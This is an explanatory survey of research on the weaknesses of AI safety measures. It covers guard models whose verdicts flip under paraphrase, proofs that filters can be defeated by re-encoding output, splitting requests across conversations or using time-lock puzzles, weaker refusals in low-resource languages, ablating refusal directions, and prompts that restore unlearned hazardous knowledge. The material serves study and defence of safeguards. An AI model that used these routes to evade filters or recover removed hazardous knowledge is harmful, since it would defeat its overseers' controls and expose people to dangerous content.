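It is hard to tell whether a paraphrase of toxic language keeps its meaning, because the wording is part of the harm. In one published pair, a demand to seclude "mentally challenged individuals" from society becomes a recommendation to separate them for their own protection and society's benefit, and Llama Guard's safety score rises from 0.26 to 0.87. The paraphrase is still demeaning, but it is milder, so some increase is reasonable. Technical instructions work just as well in polite language, so we can't infer from the rates for hate speech how often a guard would miss a reworded technical hazard.

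### Training for the same score

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to fix the problem. For each set of paraphrases they calculated a single target score, then trained the guard to give every version that score. If p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n versions and t is the target, training minimises

(|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

Training a guard for consistency needs no human labels, but a guard that gave every text a score of 0.9 would be perfectly consistent and block nothing. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that answer questions about medical images by adding a second training term that rewards correct answers. Pinneri and Louizos had no correct answers to train on, so much depended on their choice of target.

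Suppose a guard scores five versions of a harmful response 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, where higher means safer. The mean is 0.506, so a guard trained towards it would learn to call all five versions safe, including the three it had caught. In the experiments, averaging produced the fewest flips overall, but it did this by pushing scores upwards. In both the larger and smaller guard groups, the confidently unsafe band had no flip rate to report, and benchmark accuracy fell by about 1%. The median, which ignores extreme values, lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

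Their own method sets the target according to how the scores are spread after converting them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0 and 1. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, which here is 0.20. If the scores are balanced, the target is the 40th percentile. If a few versions score much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile, on the assumption that the low scores are false alarms. But those scores may belong to the only versions in which the guard detected the harm, and training would then teach it to miss the harm in those too.

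The flip rate, averaged over the six guards and three bands, fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and fell slightly for the sixth.

But the average over bands exaggerates the improvement, because a response can change bands without changing its verdict. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides all of a guard's log-odds by the same constant. For the smaller ShieldGemma, this cut the flip rate in the confidently unsafe band from 53% to zero without changing any verdicts. Rates split only at 0.5 don't have this problem, and the table gives them before and after the training. It also gives rates for four writing styles that the training had not included (Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk), but these are available only by band, so they are less reliable.

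| Guard | Scored below 0.5 | Scored 0.5 or above | New styles: confidently unsafe | New styles: confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 58% → 37% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 85% → 27% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 20% → 17% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 27% → 17% | 49% → 30% |
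| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 42% → 18% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 55% → 25% | 12% → 10% |

Flips from unsafe to safe, which let harmful content through, became rarer for every guard, although at least a third of the responses scored as unsafe still had a paraphrase that passed. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common for five of the six guards. These increases are small in percentage terms, but they apply to far more responses. A rate of 0.06%, for example, is only possible with more than 1,500 safe responses, so an extra percentage point would mean at least 15 more flips. In the new styles, flips from confidently safe rose for three guards and fell for three. Some of these guards have probably become more suspicious in general, as well as better at recognising the same message in different words.

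### Re-encoding and assembling

Better training can lower these rates, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that it can't bring them to zero. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A perfect filter against malicious software would need such a procedure. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but virus detection shows that the problem is still hard in practice.

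Their second result covers ordinary text of limited length. It makes four assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as encryption, to its own output.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter has no way to tell which one, if any, the user has in mind.
- The filter sees only the output.
- A disguised harmful text still counts as harmful if the user can recover it.

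Under these assumptions, even the library notice from the first section is suspect, because some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that notice, and the user might know the code. To stop every disguised harmful text, a filter would have to block the notice and, by the same argument, every other text, so its only options are to allow everything or nothing.

Paraphrase doesn't meet the second assumption. Anyone who reads English can understand an English paraphrase, so the user has no secret that the filter lacks. The proof doesn't rule out a guard that understands English as well as its users do and handles every paraphrase correctly. The label flips that Pinneri and Louizos measured are therefore a weakness of particular guards.

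Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is harder to answer by improving the filter's grasp of meaning. A user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something that the filter would have blocked as a whole. Their example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also appear in legitimate programs, so a filter could understand each piece perfectly and still have no reason to block it. The argument assumes that the filter can't connect the conversations, and that the user knows or can find out how the pieces fit together.

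Even a filter that allowed only two different responses could leak any text one bit at a time, if the model followed instructions reliably enough. At eight bits per character, the library notice would take 656 separate answers. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that someone who needs the finished text to put its letters in order learns nothing from getting the letters. The risk is greatest when the pieces contain expertise that the user lacks and the user can supply the overall plan.

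### Filters that compute less than the model

A safety filter adds cost and delay to every response, so developers usually want it to be much smaller than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. MIT lecture notes (2026) describe such a filter as "substantially cheaper than the model it guards".

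The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing. A harmful request hidden in such a puzzle looks random to a filter that lacks the time to solve it, but a model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request.

A second theorem covers output filters and holds even when the filter is not weaker than the model. For any model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem concerns harm that is hard to judge from the text, such as the consequences of a complicated business plan.

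They concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived, because these models have to look for hidden puzzles in their prompts and obey what they find. But they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks in cryptography, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Their paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference under a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

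Unlike a time-lock puzzle, a reworded set of instructions may be recognisable to a small guard. But size does seem to matter. Feng and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of three guard families and found that, on average, an added refusal misled the smaller version more often, by about six to seven percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* found that larger judges were not always more robust, so developers can't rely on size alone.

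### Failure rates against real users

A worst-case proof shows that some text or strategy defeats a filter, but not how often real users will find it. The theorems allow for a filter that stops 99% of harmful responses as well as one that stops 10%. Most people don't encrypt their requests, and most models aren't built to answer encrypted ones.

Developers can also avoid some of the theorems' assumptions. A guard that reads the prompt and response together, as Llama Guard already does, may see the instruction to disguise the output. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their all-or-nothing result doesn't cover such a guard. The prompt supplies some of the missing context, but it may contain a program whose effect is unclear until it runs, and the guard still doesn't read pieces from separate conversations together. For those cases, Glukhov and colleagues recommend standard computer security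 measures, such as monitoring users and limiting who can access what.

Reading the prompt can also cause a safety filter to make errors. Pinneri and Louizos scored a set of handwritten refusals after many different prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976 with the larger Llama Guard, but after one prompt it scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal. The sentence was equally harmless every time, so the prompt must have affected its score.

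Tests give a filter's failure rate only for the texts and methods tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a stronger guarantee. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic language and recorded the internal vector that each produced for 10,000 toxic statements. They then drew boxes around these vectors and calculated whether the classifier would flag every point inside. Each classifier would miss at least one point in every arrangement of boxes they tried.

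The proof applies to a particular filter, and it depends on how well the boxes represent harmful text. A box around scattered points also encloses a lot of empty space, so some of the failing points may not correspond to anything a person could write, and nobody can convert them back into sentences to check. The boxes can also leave out real toxic statements. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic statements that the researchers had set aside for checking.

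There is even less evidence on technical hazards. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the wrappers that most misled GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 changed no verdicts on malware and hacking, and most of the verdicts they did change were in categories where the harmful content is prose. But GPT-4o-mini's result comes from only 17 replies, and zero changes in 17 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Instructions in chemistry or biology are also mostly prose, so a good result on code may not carry over to them.

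## Do refusals and safety filters work equally well in every language?

No, but the gap between languages has changed since researchers first measured it in 2023. The safest recent models refuse about equally often in every language tested, and 22 of the 61 model configurations in one 2026 study gave their highest share of unsafe answers in English. Some open models still refuse less reliably outside English, including one that complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik. Guard models trained on several languages lose little accuracy outside English, though few tests cover the languages with the least text.

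### What has changed since 2023

Two studies from 2023, one led by Zheng-Xin Yong and the other by Yue Deng, found that the chatbots of the time refused far less often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The usual explanation was that a model had learned enough of a language such as Swahili to answer questions in it, but its developers had trained it to refuse mainly in English.

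The leading models no longer show this gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety, first on 670 English prompts and then on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including the English ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The other twelve averaged 0.03 lower on the full set, though three scored slightly higher. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so these differences understate the gap between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. But the choice of model matters much more than the language, since scores on the full set ranged from 0.17 to 1.00.

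Developers publish some results by language in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven are major languages, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves in Swahili or Javanese.

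### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

The most detailed recent study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), does include those two. It used MultiJail, a set of 315 mostly harmful requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It tested 16 models, each with up to four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. Most of the models were the smaller, cheaper members of their families, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

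| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe responses, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, in line with the older studies. Grok configurations showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest in the versions that don't reason before answering (35.4% and 18.8%).

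Counting 22 configurations makes this English reversal look more widespread than it is, because different settings of the same model behave much alike. When each model is counted once, six of 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek's four configurations are one model with an unsafe rate of about 3%, so the safety ranking of its languages depends on a small number of requests.

A low unsafe rate in a language such as Javanese might only mean that the model doesn't understand the language. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having another model flag responses that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged about 4% of the Javanese responses and under 2% of those in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these responses and the requests the provider had blocked, the unsafe rate was 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili, 12.5% in Bengali and 22.3% in English. The researchers also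 read 300 examples from the configurations that did worst in English. Typically, the model answered in detail in English and refused briefly in the other language.

GPT-5.2 graded every response, and its errors could explain part of the gap. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses and agreed with 93% and 97% of its verdicts. The sample included only 30 responses per language, and the researchers relied on Google Translate for most languages. In a larger comparison of three AI judges, the verdicts differed on 16% of the Javanese responses and 9.5% of the English ones. If GPT-5.2 missed harm more often in Javanese, English would look worse by comparison.

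Nobody has explained why some configurations are least safe in English. Requests written in English may lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English on XSafety, a separate set of requests. But XSafety relies on machine translation, so it could have the same problem. Compared with the first test, eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones were least safe in English on XSafety, so a model's weakest language depends partly on the questions.

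### Separating the model, the language and the request

An overall unsafe rate can't show why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in general or weak in that language, or the particular request may be harder to recognise there. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to distinguish a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the model is the pupil, and a safe response is the right answer:

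P(safe) = s(a[(t + d) − (b + g + u)]),

where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | How safe the model is in general |
| d | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| b | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| g | How much harder the language makes requests in general |
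| u | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| a | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, d, g and u are zero by definition. If a = 2, t = 1.5 and b = 0.2, the chance of a safe response in English is s(2 × 1.3), or 93%. In Thai, suppose d = −0.1 and g = 0.2. If the request has no special gap in Thai, u = 0 and the chance is s(2 × 1.0), or 88%. If u rises to 1 and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 50%, and at u = 2 it is 12%. The average for Thai would barely move, because the model is as safe as before on every other Thai request.

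The same responses could fit a difficult language with small gaps or an easy language with large ones. To settle this, the researchers assumed that most gaps are close to zero and picked as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages. In their simulations, this way of choosing anchors works well when about as many requests get harder as get easier, but fails when half of all requests get harder and none get easier.

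The gaps help predict held-out responses, since including u raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.940. However, which gaps are largest depends on the baseline language, which here is English. With other baselines, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English, but two baselines shared on average only about 55 of their 100 largest gaps.

English had the highest unsafe rate overall, but low-resource languages had more requests with unusual gaps. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the anchor set had a gap larger than the language's general effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so testing each request only once will be least reliable in those languages.

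### Translation errors and types of harm

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible. The average gap was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. In the Thai example above, that is the difference between a 70% and an 85% chance of a safe response.

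A few bad translations had much larger effects. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming the car up, and it had one of the largest gaps in the study. Answering that question isn't a safety failure, so some of the most extreme gaps are probably faults in the test. Others may come from cultural mismatches. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with very large gaps and found a mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

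Zhang and colleagues also report that requests about theft, property crime and weapons transfer worse between languages than requests about discrimination. They link this to earlier evidence that language models align words for physical things less well across languages than words for abstract things. But the result for theft depends heavily on the hot-wiring request, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average for theft is 4.0, but without those seven entries it would be about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination. The average for weapons is 2.7 over 16 entries, which is stronger but still weak evidence for the pattern.

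### Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

In the same data, models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too, which suggests that refusal depends mostly on one mechanism. Studies of the internals of open models test whether this mechanism is the same across languages.

Each layer of a model represents a request as a vector, whose values are called activations. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. When they removed the English direction from a model's activations, the model complied with far more harmful requests in all 14 languages they tested. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai had nearly the same effect, and adding a direction made models refuse more.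 Models therefore seem to use much of the same mechanism to refuse requests in different languages.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can refuse in any language but separates harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. Their measurements only partly support this. On a scale where higher means better separated, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to how tightly its harmful requests cluster together.

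Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024.

| Language | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English refusal direction | Separation of harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
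| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Here, separation follows compliance much more closely. The English direction also increased refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but only partly, and the directions derived from those two languages had no reliable effect in any language. The model seems to have learned to refuse in languages it knows well, and this carries over to other languages to the extent that it represents them similarly. The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages those are. For example, Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian but much less text and software for training models.

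A model can also comply with a request but write nonsense, so compliance rates can overstate how often it gives useful help. In Belarusian, the model complied about 24% of the time, but 16% of the attempts were successful by a stricter measure. The gap could be larger in languages the model handles less well.

Models differ in how much their safety features overlap with their language features. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke the activations of three models into simpler features and compared those that predict harmful or safe responses with those that identify the language. The two kinds of feature pointed in similar directions in the later layers of Llama and Qwen but stayed largely separate in Gemma. Where they overlapped, changing the safety features could also change the language of the reply, so a change meant to make a model safer in Hindi might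 also make it worse at writing Hindi.

Other researchers are trying to strengthen the parts of a model that support refusal in more than one language. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies individual neurons that do this for both English and another language, then trains only the English safety neurons on matched requests in the two languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends the idea to pathways across several layers. It reports that updating a small fraction of the model improved safety in languages with less training data and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

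### How much safety data does each language need?

If refusal is partly shared across languages, developers may not have to write safety examples in every one. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this in 12 European languages. The researchers took two Llama models that others had altered to stop refusing and retrained them on different mixtures of languages, using pairs of responses in which one was a refusal and the other was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer.

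| Languages in the safety training | Examples | 8B model, all 12 languages | 70B model, all 12 languages | 70B model, six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

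English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in both models. In the larger model, the rate of harmful answers in Slovenian was still 19.8%, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone isn't enough. But the English set was a twelfth the size of the full one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of languages or the number of examples made the difference. In the smaller model, English-only training did better than training in all 12 languages, but it also made the model much less likely to reply in the language of the question.

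They also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. After English-only training, the average rate of harmful answers across all 12 languages was 2.5%. After Latvian-only training, the average was 20.8%, and the rate in English alone was 35%. Safety training transfers to other languages much better from a language the model handles well than from one it handles poorly, which fits Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik.

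*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that multilingual safety training improved refusals in languages absent from the training data almost as much as in the languages it included. The training also made the models somewhat worse at mathematics, and one, Olmo, began refusing many more harmless requests.

### Guard models outside English

Guard models, like the models they check, can be less reliable outside English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can do very well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never tested its judgment in them. When the training does cover other languages, the difference can be small. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.891 on English prompts and an average of 0.879 in ten Indian languages.

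The accuracy of other guards varies more by language. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guards with human judgments of responses to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard agreed with people on 100% of the Korean responses, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. With only 50 responses, the true figure for Swahili could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Gemma Guard was less accurate in all four languages. These errors also affect research, because many studies of refusal use guard models as judges. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by translating responses into English before a guard scored them.

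Training a guard separately for thousands of languages isn't practical. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13:

1. They translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages and used XLM-R, a model that had already learned from text in each of them, to turn every translation into a vector.
2. They averaged the vectors for each language and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages.
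3. They chose 13 languages that together represented every group.
4. They translated about 30,000 labelled safety examples into those languages and trained XLM-R to classify text as safe or unsafe.

The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages left out of its safety training. Training on a related language helped a little. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 across six Indian languages, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. As with refusals, the choice of training language mattered. Across 15 Indian languages, the average was 85.6 after training on Hindi and 78.0 after training on Sindhi, which has much less text.

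These results cover far fewer than 100 languages, and the 13 training languages, which Bansal and Mishra call high-resource, include Swahili. All the non-English tests behind the main comparison were machine translations, like the training data, so CREST may score higher on them than on what people actually write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a safety test that reflects local norms, the larger version scored only 56.8. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the smaller version scored 91.5 in Javanese and 80.9 in English. It probably isn't better at classifying Javanese, since a guard that flags more text of every kind would also score higher on a set of harmful requests.

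For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated test prompts directly in each language from local AI rules instead of translating them. Qwen3Guard's largest version had an F1 of 0.61 on plain requests but 0.08 when the same intent appeared in professional or bureaucratic language, a much bigger drop than most of the differences between languages above. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.85 and 0.84, but it had the advantage of being given the relevant rule with each request. The 13 language settings, which include both French and Canadian French, mostly cover well-resourced languages, so the test can't show how guards perform in languages like Tajik.

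People who speak several languages often mix them in one sentence, and a test called CSRT covers harmful requests written this way. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 0.77 on MultiJail to 0.56 on CSRT, while PolyGuard, trained on 17 languages, scored 0.78 on MultiJail and 0.81 on CSRT. Bansal and Mishra report that CREST scored 92.5 out of 100 on CSRT, but this can't be compared directly with PolyGuard's 0.81 because the two teams evidently ran or scored the test differently. Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9 in Bansal and Mishra's tests but only 0.61 in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

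## Does unlearned knowledge return when the question is reworded or translated?

Unlearned knowledge often returns when a question is reworded or translated, and translation brings back more of it than rewording within one language. Skow and colleagues almost completely removed a model's access to invented facts in the language it had learned them in, but 26% to 75% of that access survived in the other language where unlearning worked least well, depending on the method. Unlearning has worked better in tests with real hazardous knowledge, where only one of eight methods clearly failed when researchers changed the prompts. But a model that no longer answers may still hold the knowledge. In one set of experiments, reversing a change in the model's activations brought back half of the knowledge in one model and 90% in another.

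### How to make a model forget

Machine unlearning trains a model further on two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep.

The simplest methods run ordinary training backwards. A model learns by lowering its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. Used alone it tends to ruin the model, so gradient difference (GradDiff) also trains the model normally on the retain set. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, write the quantity to minimise as

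L = −a₁ × (loss on the forget set) + a₂ × (loss on the retain set),

where a₁ and a₂ set the balance between forgetting and keeping.

The first term has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in the probability of a forgotten answer lowers the term by another 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), even when the answer is already extremely unlikely, so training keeps reducing that probability long after this is necessary.

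With preference-style methods, the training pressure to forget an answer weakens sooner. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forgotten answer like a response that a human rater rejected. If r is the answer's probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss in the simplest setting is 2 ln(1 + r). Cutting r from 1 to 0.1 lowers this loss by 1.20, but the next tenfold cut lowers it by only 0.17. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pairs each forgotten answer with a reply such as "I don't know" and trains the model to prefer that reply.

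RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's activations and leaves its answers alone. It minimises

|h(forget) − c·u|² + a·|h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²,

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed random vector, and c and a are constants. When the model reads text like the forget set, the later layers receive something close to noise. When it reads other text, they receive roughly what they did before.

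All these methods need someone to choose how much forgetting is enough. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) makes that choice explicit by setting a threshold for the forget loss. The method keeps the retain loss as low as it can while holding the forget loss above the threshold, and it can switch off the forgetting part of the training once the forget loss stays there.

### What should the model look like afterwards?

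The most common test of unlearning is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since no other text mentions these authors, researchers can also train a second copy of the model on only the remaining ones. The stated goal of unlearning is to make the first model behave like this second copy, which has never seen the forgotten facts.

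Unlearning should therefore leave a model about as likely to give a forgotten answer as one that never learned it, and that probability is above zero. A model with no training data about a novelist can sometimes guess the novelist's genre correctly. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught a Llama model facts about events that happened after its release, and trained a reference model without the facts to be forgotten. The reference model gave 7.4% of the forgotten answers word for word. The model unlearned by gradient ascent gave 0.7% of them in the language used for unlearning.

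Such unnatural ignorance can reveal what a developer deleted. In a membership inference test, which tries to distinguish texts a model was trained on from texts it wasn't, the reference model had an AUC of 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. After unlearning with NPO, the AUC was 0.20. A tester who reversed the scores would separate the forgotten facts from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.80.

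TOFU's own test compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question, it divides the average likelihood of several wrong answers by the likelihood of a correct one. The unlearned model passes if a statistical test for a difference between the two models gives a p-value above 0.1. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tried seven methods on three models in English. Gradient ascent reduced the models' usefulness score to zero and still failed the test, because a ruined model doesn't resemble one that was never taught the facts. Only UNLEARN, their own method, passed. It looks for the directions in the model's weights that carry the targeted facts and removes them. A pass means only that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned and retrained models.

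The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced along with the unlearning method RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the forget set as a collection of relevant papers and documents, and the retain set as text from Wikipedia.

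WMDP has no retrained model to compare unlearned models with. Models learn this knowledge in pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, so a fair comparison would need a second pretraining run without the relevant documents. Filtering data before training, which a later section covers, produces something close to this. Choosing which documents to leave out would also be difficult, because much of the material overlaps with ordinary biology. Researchers instead use the 25% chance level as the baseline. This is a rough substitute, because a model with good general knowledge can rule out some wrong options and score higher without any dangerous knowledge.

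### Eight methods on hazardous biology

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They reworded the questions in several styles, translated them and added irrelevant text. For each version, they recorded the model's written answer and the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the model's activations.

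Zephyr-7B, the main model, scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after treatment with either RMU or ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). But one irrelevant change to the prompt raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, restoring about three quarters of the apparent loss. The answer probabilities and probe results recovered too, so the knowledge had still been in the model after unlearning.

None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery of unlearned knowledge. Three of them, including RMU, also preserved the model's general abilities. The other four, including GradDiff and TAR (which is designed to resist tampering with the model), lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so some of their robustness may be a general loss of ability.

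RMU's 30% needs a closer look, because much of it comes from the format of the answers. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were one of the four letters. The rest were refusals, explanations or gibberish, and Jang and colleagues credited each of these with the 25% that a guess would earn. About 40% of the readable answers were correct, so the total comes to

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

The ELM model reached nearly the same total in a different way, with 90% of its answers readable and about 30% of them correct.

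A new prompt could therefore raise the RMU model's score from 31% towards 40% just by getting it to reply with a letter, without retrieving any more knowledge. Jang and colleagues think this explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. To check whether bad formatting was hiding correct answers, they took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, whatever it wrote. The results closely tracked those from the written answers, and the probes found no meaningful information in the RMU model. But the 40% on readable answers is still above chance, so RMU may not have removed all the knowledge.

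### The same facts in 174 languages and scripts

The largest test of translation is a benchmark by Skow and colleagues that covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource. They taught invented facts to copies of three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using one of 27 languages for each copy. They then applied three unlearning methods, SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU, to each of the 81 copies, which produced 243 unlearned models. They made another 44 from models taught in three languages at once, for a total of 287.

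Every taught model had a matching reference model that was never trained on the forgotten facts. Residual access (R) is the share of the gap in likelihood between the two that remains after unlearning. Suppose a model learned a fact in English, and the right answer to the Russian version of the question has a likelihood of 0.40, compared with 0.15 in the reference model. If unlearning in English lowers the Russian likelihood to 0.30, R is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.40 − 0.15), or 60%. If it lowers the likelihood to 0.05, R is −40%, which means the answer is now less likely than in the reference model.

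To compare the methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each one once it had removed about 95% of the access in the language it was applied in. The table shows the share of access each method removed (1 − R), first in that language and then elsewhere.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed with only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
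| Removed with question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

A developer who tested only the original language would consider all three unlearning methods successful. Translating only the question recovers, on average, less than a tenth of the lost access to the unlearned knowledge. The methods' results differ when the answer is also in another language.

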